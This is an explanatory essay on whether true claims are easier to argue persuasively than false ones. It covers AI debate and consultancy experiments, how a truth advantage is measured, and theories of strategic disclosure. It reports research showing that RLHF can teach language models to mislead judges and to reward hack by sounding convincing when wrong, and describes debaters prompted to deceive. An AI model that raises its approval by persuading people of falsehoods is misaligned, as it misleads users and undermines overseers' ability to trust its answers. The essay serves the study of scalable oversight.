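# Whether True Claims Are Easier to Argue Persuasively Than False Ones

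## The question and the terms it needs

Scholars of rhetoric have long asked whether true claims are easier to argue persuasively than false ones. In the past decade, AI safety researchers have also taken up the question, because developers train AI systems partly on what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of claims that are well argued but false.

Suppose two equally skilled people read the same short story. An experimenter asks a question about the plot, offers one right answer and one wrong one, and tosses a coin to decide who defends which. A third person, who has not read the story and does not know how the coin fell, hears both sides and picks an answer. Over many such contests, does the right answer win more than half the time? If so, by how much, and what would shrink or reverse the margin?

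The *arguers* are the people or AI systems trying to persuade. The *judge* decides whether to accept a claim, and in some experiments is a language model standing in for a person. The *truth advantage* is how much more often judges accept a claim when it is true than when it is false, given arguers of equal skill who try equally hard. If judges accept 70% of true claims and 55% of false ones, the truth advantage is 15 percentage points. It could also be zero or negative.

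Aristotle held in *Rhetoric* that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", and that when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side have only themselves to blame. On this view, almost any counterexample can be explained away by blaming a poor advocate. The condition of equal skill rules out that explanation, provided the arguers are matched beforehand.

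### Milton's claim and its rivals

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is the poet Milton's *Areopagitica*, published in 1644 during the English Civil War. Parliament had brought back a rule that printers needed a licence before publishing, and Milton urged its members to let true and false opinions compete in print. He asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" He argued that only error needs stratagems and licensing to win. But he also conceded that truth can at first look less plausible than many errors to people whose judgment is clouded by prejudice and custom, and Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms he wanted as "partial and restricted". He left vague what makes an encounter free and open, and much modern research in effect tests different versions of those conditions.

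Most people who share Milton's view today add the condition that truth wins when the judge can check what the arguers say. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based a proposal for training AI on a conjecture of this sort, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The opposing view, an old complaint about orators, is that persuasive skill doesn't depend on truth, so a fluent speaker with no medical training can out-argue a doctor before a crowd that knows no medicine. A more pessimistic view is that false claims are easier to argue persuasively, because whoever invents a story can shape it to please. Acerbi (2019), in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, writes that misinformation has the obvious advantage of "not being constrained by reality".

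These views conflict less than they appear to. Aristotle agreed that the same technique can be used to argue either side of any question, but he denied that both sides are equally easy to argue, because the facts favor one of them. A person could also consistently hold that true claims fare well before a judge who can look things up and badly in a feed of headlines.

### Convincing, spreading and being right

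The claim that truth "wins" can mean at least three things, and writers often cite evidence about one as if it settled another.

Saying that true claims are easier to argue persuasively can mean that arguments for them are more convincing. If a judge hears a case for a claim and accepts or rejects it, the truth advantage is the judge's greater tendency to accept true claims than false ones.

It can mean that truth *spreads* more. People share some stories without believing them, and they don't pass on dull things they do believe. One of the biggest hoaxes on Facebook in 2017 was about a morgue employee whose colleagues cremated him by mistake while he was napping. It drew more than a million likes, shares and comments, though Acerbi cites it as an example of a threat that is hardly credible. His blog post *Morgue employee cremated by mistake while taking a nap*, which takes its title from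 the hoax, mentions highly publicised findings that falsehood travels farther and faster than truth online. Even taken at face value, such findings are about sharing and don't show how many of the people who shared a claim were persuaded by it. A hoax site with boring hoaxes also loses its visitors and closes, so the falsehoods that remain in view are the appealing ones, whether or not anybody planned it. *Truth Wins*, a set of four experiments, therefore treats persuading and being shared as separate outcomes with different causes.

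Or it can mean that judges end up *accurate*. This depends on the truth advantage and also on the mix of claims that reaches the judge. Imagine a judge who accepts everything. Her truth advantage is zero, yet if nine claims in ten are true she is right 90% of the time. Give her equal numbers of true and false claims and she drops to 50%. With that even mix the two measures move together:

accuracy = 50% + half the truth advantage

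If half the claims were true, the judges above, who accept 70% of true claims and 55% of false ones, would be right 57.5% of the time. This is one reason experimenters like an even split. They also need to know what the judge could have guessed without hearing any arguments, so *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) included "naive" judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

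### How a debate runs

In a *debate*, two arguers defend opposing answers before one judge. Irving and colleagues described it as a game in which two AI agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a false statement stand.

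In their example, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes one in Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can't find another statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never surveys everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the weather in February, or other destinations like Hawaii. The debaters choose a single line of argument, and the judge needs to understand only the point where it ends.

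In that game the agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Most experiments assign the answers instead, so that somebody always defends the false one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, give the fullest account of how this works with people. Their debaters could read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and their judges could not, a condition that researchers call *information asymmetry*. A session ran as follows:

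1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and writes down how probable each answer seems.
2. The two debaters write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge responds with questions or comments and updated probabilities, which both debaters can see.
4. Debater A writes a turn, then debater B. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation from the story.
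5. After each round the judge either asks for another or stops, and the probabilities at that moment are the verdict.

The software highlighted every passage that matched the story word for word. These *verified quotes* are the only part of the transcript that the judge can take as fact, although the debaters choose which passages to show. One round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The platform also withheld each speech until both were submitted, because the debater with the false answer often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which answer was false.

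The scoring deserves a look, since it determines what everyone is trying to do. A judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping at 80% on the correct answer costs 0.32 points and stopping at 90% costs 0.15, so a judge who expects to make that climb should pay for three more rounds but not for four. Putting 95% on the wrong answer costs 4.3 points. Under this rule judges do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. The charge for extra rounds is there because debaters with unlimited time could end up showing the judge the whole story, and the experiment would then measure reading. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer, with no charge for length.

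Khan and colleagues ran a shorter version with language models as debaters and three rounds. In each round, both models wrote at the same time, with 150 words each, and the judge read the transcript at the end. In an interactive variant, the judge could also ask questions between rounds. A tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

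### How a consultancy runs

In a *consultancy*, one arguer, the consultant, defends an assigned answer, which may be wrong, without an opponent. The judge can question the consultant. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant the false answer half the time, and the consultant and judge took turns until the judge chose to stop. The consultant had twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters with up to 500 of quotation, so that a round of consultancy held as much material as a round of debate. Instead of assigning answers at random, Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each answer. Kenton and colleagues did the same in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and also used questions on which the consultant knew nothing that the judge did not.

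In a consultancy, the judge knows that the consultant may be lying and has to detect any lie alone. If the consultant leaves out the passage that would refute their case, nobody else will point it out. Debate and consultancy can therefore give different truth advantages even with the same arguers, judge and questions.

Some critics object to forcing arguers to defend falsehoods. An ordinary AI assistant argues for the answer it has reached, so a consultant made to defend an answer it would reject may be an artificially weak basis for comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead uses an *open consultancy*, in which the model works out its own answer and then argues for it. Its version of debate adds a critic who may agree or disagree with that answer. This is closer to how developers would use such a procedure, but it makes a truth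 advantage harder to measure. When a model argues only for its own conclusions, its false claims come from the questions it got wrong, which are probably the harder ones. A gap between true and false claims could then reflect the difficulty of the questions. Forced assignment removes that problem by having the same arguer defend both sides of the same question.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of training a language model on what people like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow a user's instructions. They then show people competing answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model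 scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use a reward model because having a person grade every answer would cost too much.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. Elasky and colleagues point out that in areas such as creative writing or the design of scientific experiments, training still relies heavily on human experts' labels or other models' ratings. *Approval-based training* means any method that trains a model to produce outputs that judges rate highly, whether the judges are humans or models.

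Truth does not enter this process directly. Lambert notes that the answer a person picks is often not correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen, perhaps because it is clearer or less wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three easily confused quantities: what the developer wants, such as correctness; what people approve when they judge in limited time, with the usual shortcuts and blind spots; and the score the model receives in training, which approximates that approval and shares its faults. A model is *reward hacking* when it raises its score without getting better at what the developer wanted, and one way to do that is to become more convincing when wrong.

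The truth advantage determines how much rewarding approval favors true answers. Suppose a model earns one point when the judge accepts its answer and zero otherwise. If it replaces a false answer with an equally well-argued true one, it gains on average exactly the truth advantage, which is 0.15 points for the judges who accept 70% of true claims and 55% of false ones. If the advantage is zero, the model gains nothing by being right, and if it is negative, being right lowers its average score. Michael and colleagues explain that when annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

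Consultancy was designed as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person who lacks the relevant knowledge hears from one expert who may be unreliable. But the experimenter makes the consultant argue for a false claim half the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF may be right far more often and may mislead without being told to.

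## How a truth advantage is measured

Researchers measure the truth advantage in several ways, and their results come in units that are easy to mix up.

### One arguer on both answers

The most direct method is to have the same arguer defend both the right and the wrong answer to a question. This is easy with a language model, because it can argue each side in a separate session, with no memory of the other. People remember what they argued, so studies with human arguers usually assign sides at random and rely on having many arguers to even out differences in skill.

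Let *t* be the share of true claims that judges accept and *f* the share of false claims that they accept. Then

truth advantage = *t* − *f*

With equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy is 50% plus half of that:

accuracy = (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the true claims a consultant argues for and 60% of the false ones. The truth advantage is 20 points, and accuracy is (1 + 0.8 − 0.6) / 2, or 60%. A more suspicious judge, who accepts 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones, has the same advantage and accuracy. But the first judge accepts false claims six times as often, so a study should report the acceptance rates for true and false claims, *t* and *f*, as well as the difference.

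In a debate, a judge who picks one answer thereby rejects the other. If the truth wins a share *p* of debates, judges accept true answers at the rate *p* and false answers at the rate 1 − *p*, which gives

truth advantage = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Accuracy in a debate is *p*, the rate at which the truth wins. If the truth wins 60% of the time, its advantage is 20 points, the same as in the consultancy with the 80% and 60% acceptance rates. Comparing the debate's 60% with the consultancy's 20 points would be comparing accuracy with advantage.

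### Tournaments and Elo ratings

Debates between copies of one model measure *p* without interference from differences in skill, but they can't show whether one model argues better than another. To compare models, Khan and colleagues ran a *cross-play* tournament, in which different debaters argue against each other. They made 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote several arguments and submitted the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive (*best-of-N*), or revised their arguments after criticism. The debaters played 40 matches over four rounds. Each pair argued the same questions twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither gained from having the easier side. The average win rate over both assignments measures persuasive skill, and it can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

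The researchers turned these win rates into *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use. If a debater's rating exceeds the opponent's by *g* points, then

predicted win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

A computer searches for the set of ratings whose predictions come closest to the actual results. To bring truth back in, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two further ratings, one for its performance with correct answers and one for its performance with incorrect answers. The gap between these two ratings predicts how often the truth would win if the debater met its own copy:

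| Correct rating minus incorrect rating | Truth wins | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| 50 | 57% | 14 points |
| 100 | 64% | 28 points |
| 200 | 76% | 52 points |
| 400 | 91% | 82 points |

A win rate of *p* corresponds to a lead of *g* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points, so a true claim that wins 75% of the time leads by about 191 points.

Separate ratings also show why equal skill matters. Suppose a strong debater is rated 200 with correct answers and 80 with incorrect ones, and a weak debater is rated 40 and 0. When the strong debater has the correct answer, the rating gap is 200 − 0 = 200, and the truth should win 76% of the time. When the weak debater has it, the gap is 40 − 80 = −40, and the truth should win only 44% of the time. A mismatch in skill can therefore favor the falsehood, even though each debater would show a positive truth advantage when matched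 against itself (33 percentage points for the strong one and 11 for the weak one).

These conversions are predictions that assume a single number captures how well a debater argues each kind of answer against any opponent. Khan and colleagues therefore also ran debates between copies of the same debater, on a separate set of questions, and counted how often the judge was right. The ratings also depend on the judge, since one who can't tell good arguments from bad will give every debater nearly the same rating.

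### Movement in belief

Most studies of persuasion ask people how strongly they believe something, expose them to an argument, and ask again. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before talking to a language model. The model argued for the proposition if the person's rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. The score is

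persuasion = (belief after − belief before) × *s*

where *s* is 1 if the model argued for the proposition and −1 if it argued against. Somebody who goes from 70 to 55 under a model arguing against has moved 15 points in the model's direction. As a check, other participants rated a proposition but talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Any movement in that group came from something other than the arguments.

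A researcher can calculate a truth advantage from such data by subtracting the average movement on false claims from the average movement on true ones. This requires claims known to be true or false, but many persuasion studies use opinions. Moore and colleagues, for example, included the proposition that social media are making people stupid, which nobody can mark right or wrong.

The size of the measured effect also depends on when the second rating is taken. Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message. About half of the people they analysed barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partly back, so a researcher who stopped after the first message or two would have recorded a larger effect.

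A harder problem is that beliefs start at different places on the scale. Suppose that, on a 0-to-100 scale, an arguer raises belief in a true claim from 80 to 90 and belief in a false one from 20 to 44. The false claim gained more points, 24 against 10, but the true claim gained a larger share of the points available to it, 50% of 20 against 30% of 80. Both measures are legitimate, and a reader can't choose between them without knowing where people started. The assignment rule of Moore and colleagues guarantees at least 50 points of room, because the model always argues towards the farther end of the scale.

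### Counting switches

On a question with two possible answers, an experimenter can have the arguer always oppose the judge's first answer and count how many judges switch. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used this design in three of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer, which was correct for half the participants. The truth advantage is the percentage of initially wrong participants who switched to the right answer minus the percentage of initially right participants who switched to the wrong one.

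When half the judges begin right, the formula for accuracy is the same as before. When the share is different, a contrarian adviser can have a truth advantage and still do harm. Let *k* be the share of judges who begin with the right answer:

accuracy afterwards = *k*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *k*)*t*

If *t* is 80%, *f* is 60% and 80% of judges start out right, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 48%. Accuracy falls even though true claims are 20 points more persuasive than false ones, because four times as many judges start out right as start out wrong, which leaves more people to mislead than to correct.

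Some judges would switch even if the adviser said nothing useful, because they were guessing in the first place. Jones and colleagues set the chance of this at

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

where *c* is the judge's confidence in her first answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. One way to understand the formula is that she knows her answer a share *c* of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which lands on the other answer half the time. A pure guesser would switch 50% of the time and a certain judge never. An adviser who wins over 60% of judges has beaten chance by 20 points if their confidence was 0.2, where the baseline is 40%, and by 55 points if it was 0.9, where the baseline is 5%.

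The baseline affects the truth advantage whenever people who begin right and people who begin wrong differ in confidence. If the first group's confidence averages 0.8 and the second's 0.4, their baselines are 10% and 30%. Chance alone would then produce a 20-point advantage for truth. The formula assumes that stated confidence predicts how often people change an answer for no reason. Researchers could measure this directly by having a control group answer the same question twice.

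Repeated conversations with the same adviser also make a truth advantage harder to measure. In some of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, one adviser was right in each of the first four conversations and another was wrong in all of them. A participant might then accept a true claim in the third conversation because it is well argued or because the adviser has already been right twice. When the researchers pooled their experiments, they counted only first conversations, when the adviser had no track record, and those last conversations in which they had varied truth independently of the adviser's track record.

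### What can create or hide an advantage

The size of a measured truth advantage depends on which false claims the true ones are compared with. Khan and colleagues took their questions from a reading test whose annotators had marked the most tempting wrong answer, and they set that answer against the correct one. They kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time got right and that fewer than half got right with 45 seconds to look at the text. The false answers were therefore more plausible than randomly chosen ones, which made it harder to argue more persuasively for the correct answer.

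The accuracy of naive judges, who hear no arguments, shows how much of an advantage was there beforehand. If they pick the right answer 60% of the time, truth has a 20-point advantage before anybody speaks. A debate that raises accuracy to 70% brings the total to 40 points, and only half of that is due to the arguments. Khan and colleagues also compare each procedure with an expert judge who has read the whole text:

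share of gap recovered = (accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

If naive accuracy is 50% and expert accuracy is 90%, a debate that reaches 70% recovers half the gap. As a different check, Jones and colleagues showed some participants in one experiment only a message naming an answer, with no argument for it. If true answers had the same lead over false ones there as in conversation, their plausibility alone could explain it.

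Commercial language models make a truth advantage harder to measure because their developers train them to be honest. A model that defends falsehoods badly will produce a truth advantage that a debater willing to lie would not. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. Giving those debaters advice on how to deceive made the judge more accurate, largely because they admitted that they were defending the wrong answer. If a debater always confessed, the judge would be perfectly accurate, but the experiment would not measure how persuasive the arguments were. The researchers therefore gave both sides the same instructions, which they chose by how often a debater won across both right and wrong answers.

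Jones and colleagues found that their models conceded in 8.0% of conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend the truth. Almost half of the concessions came from a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to argue that the starter would reach half its tenth-day size on day five, when the answer is day nine, and it conceded 54% of the time. Leaving out the 12 concessions among the 677 conversations in their pooled analysis shrank the estimated truth advantage by about a fifth. This may overcorrect, since a model sometimes concedes because the participant has argued well, which is part of the advantage that truth is supposed to have. The problem may also be fading. In their last experiment, which used a newer model and left out the questions with the most concessions, the model never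 conceded in 702 conversations.

Refusals can also make true claims look easier to argue than they are. Suppose a model persuades 60% of judges whichever side it argues, but refuses a fifth of its false assignments. If the experimenter scores refusals as failures, the acceptance rate for false claims drops to 48%, producing a 12-point truth advantage even though the model argues both sides equally well. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models and found that the models' rankings depended heavily on the test. The average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Scoring refusals as zero lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. The researchers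 point out that this scoring describes a model as deployed, while leaving refusals out describes how persuasive it can be when it complies.

Even a model that never concedes or refuses may argue better for what it would have said anyway. On questions it can answer correctly, the true side is also the side it would take if asked neutrally, so an apparent advantage of truth could be an advantage of sincerity. To separate the two, an experimenter needs arguers who are sometimes mistaken. Jones and colleagues had some people act as advisers and assigned them sides regardless of their own earlier answers. The advisers did worst when they defended a false answer they had rejected, persuading 26% of the participants who disagreed with them in the last conversation, compared with 43% when they defended a false answer they had chosen. Knowing that they are lying seems to make people less persuasive,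 at least if they are amateurs. But advisers did well when they argued for the true answer to a question they had initially got wrong, which sincerity can't explain.

Finally, researchers can sort arguments by whether the arguer was told to defend a true answer or by whether the argument itself is true, and the two don't always match. In the same experiment, people defending true answers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. One person argued for a correct answer about a balloon by claiming that helium makes it defy gravity, and the judge who believed this reached the right answer for a false reason.

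The mismatch is worse where experimenters ask people to write honest and dishonest messages, since an honest writer can be wrong and a liar can be right by accident. Suppose true messages are accepted at rate *t* and false ones at rate *f*, and a fifth of the honest messages are false and a fifth of the dishonest ones are true. The honest messages then have an average acceptance rate of 0.8*t* + 0.2*f*, and the dishonest ones 0.8*f* + 0.2*t*. The difference is 0.6(*t* − *f*), so a real advantage of 20 percentage points would be measured as 12.

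### Language models as stand-in judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use language models instead. In 2026 several groups compared the two, and the results suggest that language models don't simulate well how people change their minds.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the poster. The models' agreement with the posters' decisions ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since exactly half the replies had succeeded, the best model matched the human outcome 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because a poster who never read a reply would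 not have marked it. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with the humans, so averaging a panel of models would not fix the problem. Humans favoured replies that introduced new material and sounded confident. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, and they gave emotional appeals too little weight.

The models also differed greatly in how readily they accepted replies. The error rates reported by Chen and colleagues imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% and 27%. The differences are nearly the same, at 9 and 11 points. A truth advantage is also a difference between two acceptance rates, so it may vary less from judge to judge than the rates themselves do.

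In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They then had six models simulate each person from their demographic details, personality and starting opinion. On average, five of the six models came close to the human results, with no bias in either direction. But their simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts, and they could not predict which comments people would find convincing. When the models also had to generate the starting opinion, the simulation failed, and the personal details did not help.

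A judge's average result can be right even when the judge responds to the wrong things, and this can change which arguer looks best. Moore and colleagues found that a prompted language model moved towards the position of even a naive persuader, whereas a simulator that tracked a network of linked beliefs moved slightly away. Swapping one simulated judge for another also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. The belief-tracking simulator scored about the same as real people for human-likeness (81 against 80), while the prompted model scored 65. A language model gave these scores, so the comparison partly relies on the kind of system being tested.

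Models do better when they only have to pick the stronger argument. *MA²P* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for persuasion, reports moderate agreement of 0.55 between a model and two computer science students who compared persuaders. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that earlier checks against humans found strong agreement for tests that score arguments and mixed agreement for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Choosing the better case in a debate is closer to scoring arguments than to measuring such changes, which gives some support to research that relies on model judges.

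The Reddit studies concern opinions, so they can't show whether a model judge would overstate or understate a *truth* advantage. Khan and colleagues compared human and model judges more directly, using questions with right answers. Debate raised accuracy over naive guessing by 28 points for both kinds of judge, although the humans were more accurate throughout. The two kinds of judge agreed less about how individual debaters ranked. Model judges rated one version of Claude 2.1 at 79 and one of GPT-3.5 at −60, a gap that predicts a 69% win rate for Claude. With human judges, the two debaters produced very similar results.

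## Why true claims may be easier to support, and when they are not

Someone defending a false claim has to invent something or leave something out, and an opponent who knows the facts can point this out. Irving and colleagues relied on this asymmetry for their conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and wrote that only experiments can show where it holds.

Other researchers have since worded the conjecture differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it as the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying, and asks whether this still holds for statements that people can't easily fact-check. Michael and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than the truth. Their version comes closest to what a truth advantage requires, because an honest debater has to expose the opponent's false case and also keep the judge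 from rejecting a true one. Being able to refute lies easily doesn't help much if true claims are just as easy to attack.

### How a debate corners a liar

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all hundred. Alice must also state how many primes are in each half of the range. There are 15 below 50 and 10 above, so to reach 26 she must give a wrong figure for at least one half. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about seven splits they disagree about a single number. If Alice has to claim that 51 is prime, the judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins. Counting the primes below a billion would take only about 30 splits.

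The researchers generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer questions in a class called P on its own. If one arguer presents solutions for it to check, it can answer questions in the class NP. If two arguers debate, it can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake.

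A human judge also has to do things that the program does by definition. She must get the last small question right, even in a subject she has never studied. She must treat one exposed falsehood as decisive, even if the same debater made another point that moved her. And she must be willing to give up her initial beliefs. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it agrees with one's prior beliefs instead of by its logic. An honest debater may lose because the judge rejects a premise that both debaters know to be true. The researchers expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability but didn't know whether people are above it.

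The debaters must also be unable to forge the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In their experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge and saw nothing else. Neither program could misreport a pixel. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The honest debater won only 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its story and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, those two figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to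 one lie.

### Evidence that arguers can hide but not forge

Economists had already studied arguers who can hide facts but can't fake them. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart lists a lower lifetime cost for one model. Even if the chart is accurate, the customer should wonder what other charts the salesman has not shown.

Suppose a laboratory rates furnaces from 1 to 5, all five ratings are equally common, and every seller has a certificate to show or withhold. A customer who sees no certificate might begin by assuming the average rating, 3. Sellers of furnaces rated 4 and 5 then show their certificates. The remaining furnaces are rated 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 do better by showing theirs. That leaves furnaces rated 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs too. Only sellers with a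 1 stay silent, and the customer can infer their rating from their silence. Economists call this process *unraveling*. The customer learns every rating correctly, even though all her information comes from people who want to sell her a furnace.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, concluded that a judge who can reason this way, and who knows what the arguer wants and might be hiding, may not need competing arguers. Competition can help a more naive judge. If the customer always takes silence to mean 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, and she overrates two furnaces in five. But if a rival has also seen the certificates and profits when she thinks badly of the furnace, the rival reveals the 1s and 2s, the seller reveals the 4s and 5s, and she is right to take silence to mean 3. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate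 the general result that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some arguer wants the judge to know it. Two sellers who both want a high price would not meet that condition, because neither would want to reveal a 1.

Silence counts less against an arguer who may have nothing to show. Suppose that half the furnaces were never tested, and that the customer can't tell whether a silent seller has an untested furnace or is hiding a certificate. The untested furnaces average 3, and sellers with 1s and 2s also stay silent, so the average silent seller has a furnace worth about 2.6. A seller with a 2 now gains by staying silent. If only a tenth of the furnaces are untested, the average falls to 1.7 and sellers hide only the certificates for 1s. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) analyse a model of this kind in which each arguer has separate evidence,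 and add a cost of disclosing it, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret.

When disclosing evidence costs money, adding an arguer can leave the judge worse off, even if the two arguers want opposite things. An arguer with moderately good evidence expects the other's disclosures to move the judge, on average, towards his own belief. He therefore gains less by paying to show his own evidence and does so less often. The effect reverses when concealing evidence costs money, and each additional arguer then makes the others more forthcoming. US regulators imposed a penalty of this kind in 2015, when they fined Honda $70 million for failing to report death and injury claims.

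If sellers can forge certificates for free, every seller shows a 5. The customer learns nothing and goes back to assuming 3, so true claims lose their advantage. In debate experiments, verified quotes prevent this kind of forgery.

### Choosing which evidence will exist

An arguer who decides which tests to run has more power than one who only decides which results to show. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, demonstrate this with a prosecutor who must report everything he finds. The judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones, and she convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Without an investigation she acquits everyone, and after one that reveals exactly who is guilty she convicts 30 people.

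The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, but she can't do better by ignoring it. She also can't infer anything from what he withholds, because he reports every result.

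In this example, the judge accepts the claim that a defendant is guilty for all of the guilty and 43% of the innocent, which gives the claim a truth advantage of 57 percentage points. Yet she gets 70 cases right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without listening. When an arguer controls which evidence exists, even a large truth advantage may not make the judge any more accurate.

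The prosecutor gains because the verdict is all-or-nothing, so a conviction when the judge is 50% sure of guilt counts as much as one when she is 100% sure. Whatever investigation he chooses, her belief in guilt must average 30% over all the defendants, as it does here (60 people at 50% and 40 at zero). So if his reward were proportional to the probability she stated, no investigation would raise his average reward. The example also assumes that he can find an investigation with exactly the right error rate, and that no defence lawyer orders a better one.

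### When the facts don't fit into the debate

Even with unforgeable evidence and a well-informed opponent, an honest debater may not have room to present enough evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this problem in a model called *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. Lying about a feature doesn't help, because the judge can check one and penalise the liar. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

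The judge in this model starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on each fact. But she treats the facts as a random selection, even though the debaters chose them.

If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, an honest debater can reveal all of them alone, so the most persuasive answer is the accurate one. With one more relevant feature, the most persuasive answer can be as wrong as the scale allows. Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether all ten bolts in a bridge are sound. Each bolt had an even chance of being faulty, but all ten are sound. If each debater can reveal five facts, the honest one shows five sound bolts and the other reveals irrelevant facts about the paint. The judge puts the chance that the remaining five bolts are sound at 1 in 32, and the false answer wins. Had one bolt been faulty, the honest debater could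 have won by showing it. An honest debater in this format can therefore refute a false sweeping claim more easily than they can prove a true one.

The judge goes wrong by ignoring how the debaters select their evidence, a mistake the sceptical furnace customer would not make. The opponent knows about all ten bolts and wants the judge to believe that one is faulty, so if the opponent shows no faulty bolt, there probably isn't one.

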